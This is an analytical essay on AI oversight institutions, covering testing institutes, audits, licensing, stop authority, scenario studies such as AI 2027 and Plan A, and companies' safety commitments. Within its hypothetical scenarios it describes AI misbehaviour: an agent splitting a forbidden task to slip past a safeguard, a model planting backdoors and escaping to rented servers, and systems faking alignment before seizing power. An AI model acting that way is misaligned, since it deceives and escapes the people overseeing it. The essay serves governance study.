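# Institutions for a good AI future: standards, testing, audits and the power to act

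## What oversight bodies for advanced AI do

Overseeing advanced AI means finding out whether the most capable AI systems are dangerous and making sure that someone acts on the findings. Governments, AI companies and private testing organisations share this work, and most of the public bodies involved are new. When Stix (2021) surveyed the field in *Foundations for the future*, few government institutions dealt with AI alone. Governments set up the first state institutes for testing advanced models in late 2023. The best known today are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The European Union's AI Office helps enforce a binding law, the AI Act.

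Hopeful accounts of AI's future usually assume that somebody competent does this work. How far we can rely on that assumption depends on what each body is allowed to demand, what it can find out, and whether anyone has to act on its findings.

### The vocabulary

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The newest model behind ChatGPT is an example, until better models overtake it. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might put a model in a simulated company network and record how far it gets in breaking in. An *audit* is an outside check of whether a company's safety claims are true and its controls work. An inspector might ask for logs that show whether a misuse filter was running last month. A developer can do well in one and badly in the other, because an audit examines the company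 rather than the model.

A *technical standard* is a written specification, agreed by a recognised body, for checking a product or process. Standards for electrical plugs are a familiar example. An AI standard might set how many attempts a model gets at each test task and what the tester must record.

A *regulator* is a public body with legal power to make organisations meet requirements, such as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets safety standards for cars. *Licensing* forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new medicine before approval. *Stop authority* is the power to prevent, pause or reverse the training, release or use of a model. An aviation authority uses a similar power when it grounds an aircraft type already in service. A regulator can have stop authority without a licensing system, but it must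 then detect dangers itself, because developers don't have to ask for permission.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does, including when its operator loses control of it. For example, it is an incident if an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) escapes its test environment and gets into a stranger's computer, even if it does no damage there.

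*Capture* occurs when an overseer comes to favour the interests of those it oversees, as when an inspector goes easy on a company because he hopes to work there later. *State capacity* is a government's practical ability to carry out its laws and policies. A ministry lacks state capacity if it is legally required to test every new model but has no employee who can run a test.

### Five jobs

Car safety is a useful comparison because the arrangements there are settled. As ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) recounted, the American road safety agency puts dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls, analyses the results, shares them with the public and prescribes national standards. Underneath this routine are jobs that any system of oversight has to cover. Somebody must:

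- set requirements, which means writing down in advance what a developer has to do and what result counts as too dangerous;
- gather evidence about the product;
- check that evidence independently of whoever made the product;
- decide whether the next step may go ahead, and on what conditions;
- correct matters after something goes wrong, by containing the damage, finding the cause and changing the requirements.

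One agency can do several of these jobs. Dividing them among agencies makes mistakes easier to catch, because a body that writes a test, runs it and rules on the result is badly placed to notice its own errors. But dividing them also creates more points at which information can get lost.

### One model, from training to release

In a hypothetical country with a full set of oversight bodies, the regulator publishes its requirements before a developer starts training a new model. It takes the testing method from a standards body and sets the thresholds itself. Under one threshold, a developer whose model can break into a defended company network unaided may not sell the model until its safeguards have withstood expert attackers. The developer plans its tests around these requirements.

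During training, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model and tests them itself, because nobody else has the model yet. Scores on the hacking tasks rise faster than expected. The developer sends the scores and the testing methods to the regulator and to the government's evaluation institute, which tests models and advises.

Then the company's own engineers begin to use the model, perhaps months before any customer does. The model now has access to the company's code and passwords, so it could cause a serious accident before it is released. The developer keeps logs of what the model does. The institute gets access to the model and runs its own tests, including some that the developer could not run. The UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that only governments can evaluate matters of national security, because the tests need very sensitive knowledge.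 The institute sends its findings to the regulator and to the developer, which can fix the problems they reveal. Meanwhile, an auditor checks whether the developer's reports match its logs, including whether the version the institute tested had the same safeguards as the version the engineers use. The auditor also sends an opinion to the regulator.

The regulator now has reports on the model from the developer, the institute and the auditor. It allows release to a few hundred business customers but not yet to everyone, and it requires incidents to be reported within days. Six weeks later, one customer's agent gets into a supplier's network. The developer cuts off access and reports the incident. An investigator, who may work for the regulator or for a separate body, examines the logs and finds that the safeguard failed when the agent split a forbidden task into small steps that looked harmless.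 The regulator then adds a multi-step test to its requirements, and the institute builds the test, which the next model must undergo.

On the terms their governments have set out, developers in Britain and the United States decide for themselves whether to release a model, with better information than they would otherwise have had. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its AI Safety Institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. The current US arrangements rest on a presidential order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It provides for a voluntary framework through which a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the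 American signals intelligence service, decides which models are covered. The order's section on frontier models may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

The American design limits what the government gets to see. Whether a model is covered depends only on its cyber abilities, so a model that hacks poorly but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the definition. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISSI, lists biological and chemical risks among the center's tasks, but the center works through voluntary agreements and leads only unclassified evaluations. The 30 days count back from the hand-over to trusted partners. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model still under development, but it doesn't have to do so before its own staff start using the model.

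The European Union comes closer to having a regulator. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), the AI Act puts legal duties on providers of general-purpose models, with additional duties for models that present systemic risk. The AI Office, the wider European Commission and national institutions share enforcement.

### Taking one job away

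If the regulator in the imaginary country had set no requirements, the institute could report that the model completes 60 per cent of the hacking tasks, but nobody could say whether that was too many. The developer, having already spent a great deal of money, would get to choose the threshold after seeing the score.

A regulator with requirements but no evidence must rely on the developer's declarations to enforce them, and it learns what the model can do only when everyone else does. The British institute's founders had this failure in mind when they defined its mission as minimising surprise.

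Oversight bodies test advanced AI models independently because a developer, though it knows its model best, can make mistakes or be too optimistic as a launch date approaches. If nobody else checks the model, those errors carry over into the launch decision. In the 2023 paper founding its AI Safety Institute, the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies and that outsiders could not verify the results. A second tester reduces the risk of error but does not remove it, because both testers may have the same blind spot. The government acknowledged in the same paper that evaluations may fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities, and it gave the institute the task of working on cases where evaluators underestimate a system.

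There is more dispute about whether oversight needs a public body with the power to make decisions. The British case for an advisory institute was that good tests would help governments and companies make better decisions and would provide an early warning. This argument has some merit, because a company with a reputation to protect has good reason to fix a flaw that a respected tester points out. But it is strongest when the flaw is easy to fix. If acting on the finding would mean months of delay while a rival prepares its own release, an institute with no regulator behind it can do little more than repeat its warning.

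If correction were missing, the effects would take longest to show. Everything in the story up to the incident would go the same way, but the same trick would then work on the next model, and quite possibly on competitors' models, because nobody had told their makers about it. The British plans of 2023 provided least for this job. They included routes for the public to report harms, and for companies to disclose information to safety bodies, only as possible additions to the institute's core work.

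Oversight can also fail because separate jobs aren't connected, even when someone is doing each one. In November 2026 ABC News reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. The centre may well have continued testing, but people outside government no longer received the results. Stix had proposed that some institutions specialise as *coordinators*, which link separate efforts such as testing procedures and certification schemes. The drawback, in Stix's analysis, is that the participants with the most resources tend to dominate any common position.

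### Where today's bodies came from

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and then became the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced on 2 November 2023 that the government was making it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. It has been called the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change, but some of its stated priorities did. The 2023 plans had listed biased outputs and effects on democracy among the early priorities for evaluation. The 2025 announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and added a team on criminal misuse.

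The US Commerce Department announced its plans for the American body, the US AI Safety Institute, a day earlier, on 1 November 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (USAISI)*, and set it up and staffed it over the following year. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). By 12 October 2026 it was CAISSI, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies are now supposed to write "SI", for superintelligence, though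 some still write "AI", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In this official usage "SI" covers ordinary AI systems as well as hypothetical ones that surpass human minds.

The EU's AI Office works under a statute, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models applied a year later. A small number of private organisations were already testing the most advanced systems before the state institutes opened, according to the British institute's founding paper.

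Stix warned that new institutions are hard to change once they exist and that early choices would constrain later policy. The record so far is mixed. Purposes have changed quite easily. CAISSI began as a safety institute, but its tasks now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The reliance on voluntary cooperation has lasted, and CAISSI still depends on it after two changes of name.

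### Principles and implemented rules

Almost anyone can sign up to the principle that "models should be safe", and it is hard to catch anyone breaking it, because it doesn't specify who has to do what. An implemented rule has an owner, a test, a deadline and a consequence. For example, a rule could require the developer to give the national institute access to a model at least 30 days before release. The institute would run a published set of intrusion tests, and if the model scored above a stated threshold, the regulator would forbid release until the safeguards held. A developer that released the model anyway would pay a fine. People who agreed on the principle may well disagree about every clause of such a rule.

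The American order of June 2026 makes the NSA director responsible, provides for a classified benchmark to test models, and gave officials 60 days to develop the test and the framework. But it attaches no consequence to staying out, so a developer that never offers its model breaks no rule. The voluntary safety pact that Trump asked AI companies to join in September 2026 is closer to a statement of principle, because the administration has not said how it will monitor what they do.

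Binding law does not guarantee all four parts either. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a statute can create a duty but leave its operation to later rules, while voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than legislation but carry no penalty. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is an intermediate case. It relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, so a private company can face publicity but not a fine. The EU's law imposes firmer duties, but it depends partly on unfinished technical standards, so some of its tests are incomplete. Even when the rules are complete, a regulator needs a mandate and a budget to carry them out, including staff who can run the tests before the deadline.

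## What favourable AI scenarios require of institutions

A *scenario* is a detailed story of how events could unfold, which planners use to test their plans rather than to predict the future. Several groups have published scenarios in which advanced AI goes well. In most of them, an institution at some point notices a danger, agrees to wait, or gets two rivals to accept the same rule. Working backward from that point shows roughly what the institution has to know, what it has to be able to do, and by when.

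### What goes right, and who makes it go right

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. In the simplest favourable scenarios, institutions have little to do because alignment turns out to be easy or the first very powerful system behaves well by luck.

Other common scenarios require much more of institutions. In one, no single safeguard is reliable, but together they are enough: a model passes standard tests it should have failed, a team of hired attackers finds the problem, and regulators have off switches and contingency plans ready. In another, governments do little until around 2040, when a finance firm's AI crashes the stock market, and then they require intensive vetting before anyone may use an advanced model. That last step is doubtful, because after an accident in finance, governments might well restrict AI in finance without restricting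 the training of larger models.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and co-authors, 2025) describes a scenario with two endings that depend on a single decision. In autumn 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-4 that speeds up its research fiftyfold, but there is evidence that the model is misaligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. An Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, the committee gives it up, brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. For this to happen, the evidence has to reach the committee from inside the company, and the members have to understand it and accept losing much of their lead.

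The date is less firm than the story suggests. When the scenario came out, its authors' median forecasts for human-level general AI ranged from 2028 to 2035. The better ending is not entirely happy either. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) described the story's outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, from a European think tank, contains five scenarios with two endings each, so a reader can look for whatever changes at the split. In three of the five it is mainly the technology:

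- "Plateau" ends in a mild "bright winter" if a giant training run disappoints, and in a wave of automated hacking if it succeeds.
- "Take-off" ends in prosperity if self-improving AI systems stay broadly on humanity's side, and in their seizure of power if they were only pretending.
- In "Diplomacy", researchers learn in 2029 to detect deception in AI systems, and a treaty follows. If alignment research lags instead, the United States and China drift back into competition.

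Government decisions matter more in the other two scenarios. In "Big AI", Europe avoids dependence on five American companies because it has its own large computing centre in time to train a competitive model. In "Arms race", the United States and China come close to nuclear war over Taiwan. In one ending they then let third-party auditors into their data centres and chip factories, and in the other they go to war.

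The treaty in "Diplomacy" leads to an ending called "Licensed utopia", which relies on extensive regulation. From late 2031, companies need a licence to develop advanced models and may not exceed a set capability threshold, which the member states review every year. Licensed companies must use standard alignment techniques and accept audits and on-site inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, enforces these rules because there is no time to build a new agency. Its inspectors would have to learn almost immediately how to check AI training.

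The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), produced with UK AISI and the technology ministry, sets out five possible worlds, including a hopeful one called "Augmented Growth". In it, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, humans stay involved in most work, the economy booms, and international standards keep systems mostly secure. In its summary, the office doesn't name a body that writes or enforces those standards. Security is also fairly good in "Transformation Economy", where AI is about as capable but countries cooperate little, so the office apparently sees other ways to secure systems. The office deliberately left UK government action out of the scenarios so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

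### Scenario scrutiny and Plan A

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The paper suggests that people proposing a policy test it by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story is already doing what best serves their own interests.

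Proposals for a good AI future can fail in several ways. A call for "democratic, multinational development" may not describe any actual arrangement. Retraining displaced workers has helped in the past, but it fails if AI can also do the jobs they retrain for. "Beat China" doesn't specify what the winner does next. A proposed treaty may depend on its signatories never looking for ways to cheat, without any explanation of why they wouldn't.

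Some policies miss the main problem. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a law that makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Such a law might prevent some risky releases early on, but it does little to help when OpenBrain must choose between a possibly misaligned Agent-4 and losing its lead.

As it drafted the scenario, the group wanted to have the United States and China agree to a pause, but realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology that mostly did not exist. So it added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to build that technology.

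A proposal that survives has only met a minimum standard, which is not in itself a reason to choose it. The group acknowledged that writing a detailed story can make the writer overconfident, and that anchoring on one story is perhaps the biggest risk.

The AI Futures Project has since published the prescriptive scenario that the essay promised. *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", came out on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario it recommends, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

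*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the deal would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The planners think 98.5 per cent of the existing chips could be found. The governments move the chips to licensed data centres that each side's auditors may inspect, then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. The hidden 1.5 per cent limits how long the deal can last, because the planners calculate that a secret project could use those chips to reach a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade.

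Rodriguez and Cox reported that, under the plan, each country regulates its own companies while the other countries verify what it does. The plan has no global regulator, and it requires companies to publish how they train their models.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that this is only half a deal, because it has detailed procedures for seeing what everyone is doing and almost none for deciding what to forbid. In an episode set in 2031, Chinese regulators think a new training method is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents settle the matter by shouting and bargaining. A member of the AI Futures team replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that transparency with improvised bargaining would still be a big improvement on the present. That may be right, but a government asked to put its data centres at a rival's mercy would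 probably want to know how disputes would be settled.

### The bodies these stories need

| Story | What goes right | Body responsible | What it must know | What it must be able to do, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many layers of safeguards | One check catches what another misses | Company safety teams and a regulator | Results of tests and live monitoring | Switch off models and carry out prepared plans, within a decade of the first AI that transforms the economy |
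| Regulation after an accident | Governments slow the use of powerful AI | A vetting authority | Which models exceed a set capability level | Refuse permission, soon after an accident around 2040 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland: slowdown | A company gives up a misaligned model | Joint company and government committee | Whether Agent-4 is misaligned | Withdraw it despite a close rival, by about October 2027 |
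| Centre for Future Generations: bright winter | Progress stalls and defences keep up | No single body | Ordinary cyber and biological threats | Protect essential services and biological supplies, by 2029 |
| Centre for Future Generations: agent economy | Europe keeps an alternative to American AI | EU and national funders | What computing power a competitive model needs | Finish a large computing centre, by late 2027 |
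| Centre for Future Generations: licensed utopia | Countries share safety methods and license developers | Expanded IAEA | Whether companies follow the required methods | Inspect sites and enforce licence conditions, by late 2031 |
| Centre for Future Generations: multipolar world | Rivals step back from war | Multinational auditors | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Work inside both countries' data centres, from 2028 |
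| Centre for Future Generations: cognitive revolution | AI systems stay mostly benign | None | Whether good behaviour is genuine | Act on the answer before AI runs most organisations, by 2030 |
| Government Office for Science: augmented growth | Systems stay mostly secure | International standard-setters | Which safeguards work | Get developers in many countries to use them, by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project: Plan A | Two rivals slow down together | National regulators and foreign auditors | Location and use of nearly all AI chips | Halt training at home and verify a halt abroad, by 2028 or 2029 |

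Most of these bodies need to see inside AI companies, and several need to do so before a model reaches any customer. Some of the deadlines are close. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. For a deal at the start of 2029, engineers would have to begin in 2027, or at the start of 2028 at the latest. Auditors would have to be recruited and trained in the same period.

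### A voluntary testing agreement in a fast story

Suppose a government has an agreement much like the American framework of June 2026, which provides for a voluntary 30-day testing period but gives the government no power to block a release.

Voluntary testing can work well at first. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Diplomacy" scenario, the leading company, FrontierAI, voluntarily submits its newest model to the American testing centre around New Year 2027. The testers find that the model could help people make pathogens much faster if they got round its safeguards. They ask for more time, and the chief executive agrees. The centre doesn't approve a staged release until September, so voluntary testing delays the release by about eight months.

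But months before the release, while helping engineers to improve the company's security, the model had planted hidden entry points in internal systems. Neither the company nor the testers noticed. After the release, a copy of the model uses one of them to escape and set itself up on rented servers. It makes about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft, before researchers at a nonprofit recognise its writing style. To prevent this, an agreement would have to cover the model's work inside the company and ensure that somebody read the logs of that work.

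In the faster "Take-off" scenario, the agreement fails sooner. During 2027, FrontierAI decides not to release its latest model and uses it to triple the pace of its own research. This breaks no promise, because the 30 days count back from a hand-over that never takes place. When the company publishes a model late that year, that model is already five months out of date. However thoroughly the testers examine it, the model they should be worrying about is still inside the company.

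The agreement looks even worse with the numbers from *AI 2027*. If a competitor is two months behind, a 30-day wait uses up half the lead, so a company that believes it is in a race has a strong reason not to volunteer. If research runs at 50 times its normal pace, 30 days of work equals 1,500 days at the old pace, or about four years. A company that paused for the test would lose that much progress to keep a promise its rivals need not make, while one that kept working would receive a report on an obsolete model.

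It is fairly clear how the agreement would need to change. The period it sets would have to start when staff first use a model, testers would need continuous access, and someone would need the power to halt every competitor at once. With these changes, the agreement would no longer be voluntary.

This is a harsh test for a modest policy. The AI Futures Project suggests asking instead how likely a story is in which the policy matters, and how much the writer had to contrive events to reach that outcome. "Diplomacy" needs little contrivance, at least up to September 2027. If companies still make their money by releasing models, and a month's delay costs them little, voluntary testing could do much of what its designers hoped. How much it can achieve therefore depends on how fast AI is progressing.

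### Policies that hold up across scenarios

Nobody knows which scenario will prove most accurate, so a policy that works in only one of them is risky. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* describes a search for European policies that do well in all five of the centre's scenarios. Evaluators judged more than forty ideas for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. They also rated their confidence in recommending each idea, and each picked a personal top ten. The centre kept twenty ideas, and flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw significant downsides in particular scenarios.

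Several of the twenty recommendations would strengthen oversight. The centre wants governments to hire AI experts at close to industry pay, because all its other recommendations depend on them. It also recommends basic safety research and verification tools, such as hardware tracking and tamper-evident logs, which Europe could offer to rival powers when acting as a broker between them. In a plateau, expertise would help governments manage the misuse of widely available models. Governments would need to have that expertise before a take-off, because none could build it fast enough to keep up.

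The search has a bias, though, because the centre preferred robust and tractable options to those that suit one scenario or face strong political opposition. None of the twenty would give anyone the power to license or stop a model, even though "Licensed utopia" depends on licensing. The power to stop a model looks wasteful if progress stalls, so it would tend to score badly on such a test even if it were indispensable in a take-off. A government could reduce the problem by putting the power into law early and using it only above a stated danger threshold.

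The claim that each option performs well in every future is also in some tension with the centre's warning against picking single items from the list. For example, its proposed European research centre needs computing power from the special building zones that it proposes separately, so the research centre's robustness depends on whether governments deliver the zones.

### Objections and replies

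Favourable AI scenarios can assume competent governments without saying so. Plan A states the assumption openly. Astral Codex Ten explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that benefits them. Even the portrayal of those other countries may be unrealistic. Friedman argued in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China's leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control.

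According to Rodriguez and Cox, the planners put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if it does. The planners argue that people need a worked-out target before they can judge whether a politician's proposal falls short. This seems a fair defence of writing the story, but it gives no reason to expect a capable regulator to appear. Anyone who uses the plan also has to build and pay for that capability.

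If alignment proves easy, good outcomes may need little oversight, and much of the machinery in the table would be an expensive precaution. But an easily aligned system will also serve a criminal or a would-be dictator, so someone still has to deal with misuse and decide whose goals count. People may also wrongly believe that alignment is solved. The two endings of "Take-off" share the same history up to early 2030, and in the bad one, most safety researchers are confident that alignment is solved until the AI systems seize power. Only an independent way of telling real alignment from pretence would help people in that position, and they would need it before they knew whether it was necessary.

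The most uncomfortable objection is that bodies strong enough to control AI could themselves concentrate power. "Licensed utopia" leaves a few licensed companies with enormous influence. Plan A lets governments monitor most AI computing when nearly all important work runs through AI. *Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that the plan caps computing power for services that keep no record of users' requests at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. The cap for services without that protection is 100 billion, a million times as much.

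The AI Futures team replied that surveillance would probably be worse in most of the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how developers train it. The team also said the plan would still work with far more private computing and without its ban on new advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those changes would help. But while the plan lets the United States and China punish each other for breaking the deal, it has, as the critic pointed out, no comparable way to make either government keep its privacy promises.

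## How principles become working rules, and how long it takes

A job-creation programme in Oakland, California, is political science's standard example of a policy that almost everyone supported but that achieved very little. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky described it in *Implementation* (1973), a book people often cite for the claim that outcomes depend more on how a policy is carried out than on the principles behind it. Governments and AI companies have now agreed on many principles, so it matters whether the claim is true.

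### Jobs for Oakland

In 1965 the US Congress funded public works in places with high long-term unemployment. The agency in charge, the Economic Development Administration (EDA), concentrated on Oakland, where it had $23 million to spend by 1966. The Port of Oakland was to build an aircraft maintenance hangar with federal money and lease it to World Airways. In return, the airline was to hire local people who had been out of work for a long time, most of them from racial minorities. The EDA announced 3,000 jobs.

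The airline refused any contract that would let the EDA reclaim money if hiring fell short, and agreed only to supply a hiring plan. In 1968 the Port asked for nearly $5 million more to cover rising costs. The EDA used the request to press for firmer hiring promises, and turned it down in early 1969. Meanwhile, a training scheme for the new workers needed approval from the airline, the EDA, two other federal departments and a state department. After almost two years of reviews, one of the federal departments vetoed it. The contracts for the hangar's architectural plans came only in mid-1971. After six years the EDA had spent about $10 million, and the project had created perhaps 100 jobs, few of them for the people it was supposed to help.

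Hardly anyone had opposed the project. In *The EDA in Oakland*, a review essay on the book, O'Toole (2011) notes that money was available and local organisations seemed to be in favour. Pressman and Wildavsky called the causes of failure "prosaic and everyday". Each participant had other priorities, and each could delay the rest.

The verdict on Oakland as a whole is less certain than the story of the hangar. Miernyk (1977) reports in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* that the city's mayor protested that a terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 per cent of them for minorities. Miernyk could not settle the matter because the regular employment figures covered five counties rather than Oakland alone.

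The hangar may also not have been purely a failure of implementation. The contract let the airline keep its benefits without hiring anyone in particular, which is a flaw in the policy's design. Pressman and Wildavsky themselves thought it fatal to separate design from implementation. Their case is good evidence that people should work out how to carry out a policy before they adopt it, but weaker evidence that the choice of policy matters less.

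### Seventy approvals

Pressman and Wildavsky explained the failure partly with a probability model. Suppose a project needs *n* approvals, each is granted independently with probability *p*, and a single refusal stops it. The chance of success is then *pⁿ*. With 70 approvals, that chance is about 49 per cent if *p* is 99 per cent, and about 3 per cent if *p* is 95 per cent. Raising it to 90 per cent would require *p* to be about 99.85 per cent.

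On this model, it is surprising that any government programme works. Elinor Bowen replied in *The Pressman–Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) that real approvals are often neither independent nor final. One office's consent makes the next office more likely to agree, and an official who hears "no" can ask again. Bowen therefore suggested being persistent, putting several approvals into one package, starting a bandwagon, and cutting the policy down so that it needs fewer approvals. The figures below illustrate these tactics, all starting from 70 approvals that are each 95 per cent likely.

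| Arrangement | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 70 separate approvals, one attempt at each | 3% |
| Policy reduction: only 35 approvals needed | 17% |
| Bandwagon: once the first 10 agree, each of the other 60 is 99.9% likely to | 56% |
| Packaging: 10 packages of seven approvals, each package 95% likely to pass | 60% |
| Persistence: a second attempt after any refusal | 84% |
| Persistence: up to three attempts | 99% |

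These figures are optimistic. A package of seven may be harder to pass than a single item. The persistence rows give a second request the same chance as the first, but a department that refused for a good reason will probably refuse again.

The original model has the same weakness. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that the probability estimates had no empirical basis and that the model fitted only one special case of implementation. So neither the 3 per cent nor the 99 per cent can serve as a forecast for an AI law. The comparison between rows is more useful because it shows that, in this example, allowing people to resubmit a request helps far more than halving the number of approvals. A reformer who counts only the steps would miss that difference.

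### What AI companies did with their promises

Voluntary commitments allow a rough test of the claim about implementation, because many companies have signed the same text. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments on AI to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

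The companies had all accepted the same principles, but their scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple, which signed a year after the first group, to 83 per cent for OpenAI. The average was 53 per cent.

Companies scored lowest on protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. They also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps to promote them. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-made audio and images, but half the companies had no models that produce these and so passed automatically.

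A low score may just mean that a company kept quiet. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences against theft, and some signatories hardly developed models at all. The scoring was lenient in other respects, since companies kept their points even if they also acted against a commitment. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the promises.

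Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the commitments themselves. The White House had created no way to monitor them, and much of the wording was vague, such as a promise to "advance privacy". When a principle is too vague for anyone to implement, the distinction between a failure of principle and a failure of implementation is artificial.

Companies made firmer promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining how it would meet these commitments.

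Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models. Twelve of the twenty have published a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed that six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing by late 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise.

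Publishing a framework is easier than making it thorough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve documents with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap without new science. The gap was widest in governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

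This is a demanding standard for a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But the wording affects how easily anyone can enforce the frameworks, and most use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that risk thresholds are often implicit in a company's chosen response rather than based on measurable evidence of harm. This makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has crossed its own threshold.

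California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could make companies take their promises more seriously, but they also give company lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, even if its rivals carried on. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the statement's organisers cited this decision against the company. The argument for dropping such a promise is serious. A company that stops alone falls behind, and the danger remains if a less careful competitor takes its place. But a promise to pause is most valuable in a close race, and it offers little protection if the company can withdraw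 it at that point.

A company can sincerely want everyone to pause and still refuse to go first. Such a company needs a rule that binds its rivals at the same time. Neither better project management nor broader agreement on the principle would have solved this problem. The commitments therefore only partly support the claim about implementation. Companies that sign the same text behave very differently, but whether they keep the most demanding promises depends heavily on incentives that neither the text nor their own staff can change.

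### What a delay costs

Rules that bind everyone take time to make. How much a delay matters depends on how fast AI is changing, and METR's *time horizon* is a convenient measure of that. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

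If that trend held, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) during a delay of *t* months. The table also shows the growth if progress were half as fast.

| Delay | Example | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7.2 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | A review before release | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 12 months | The wait between the EU AI Act's entry into force and its duties for general-purpose models | 10 times | 3.2 times |
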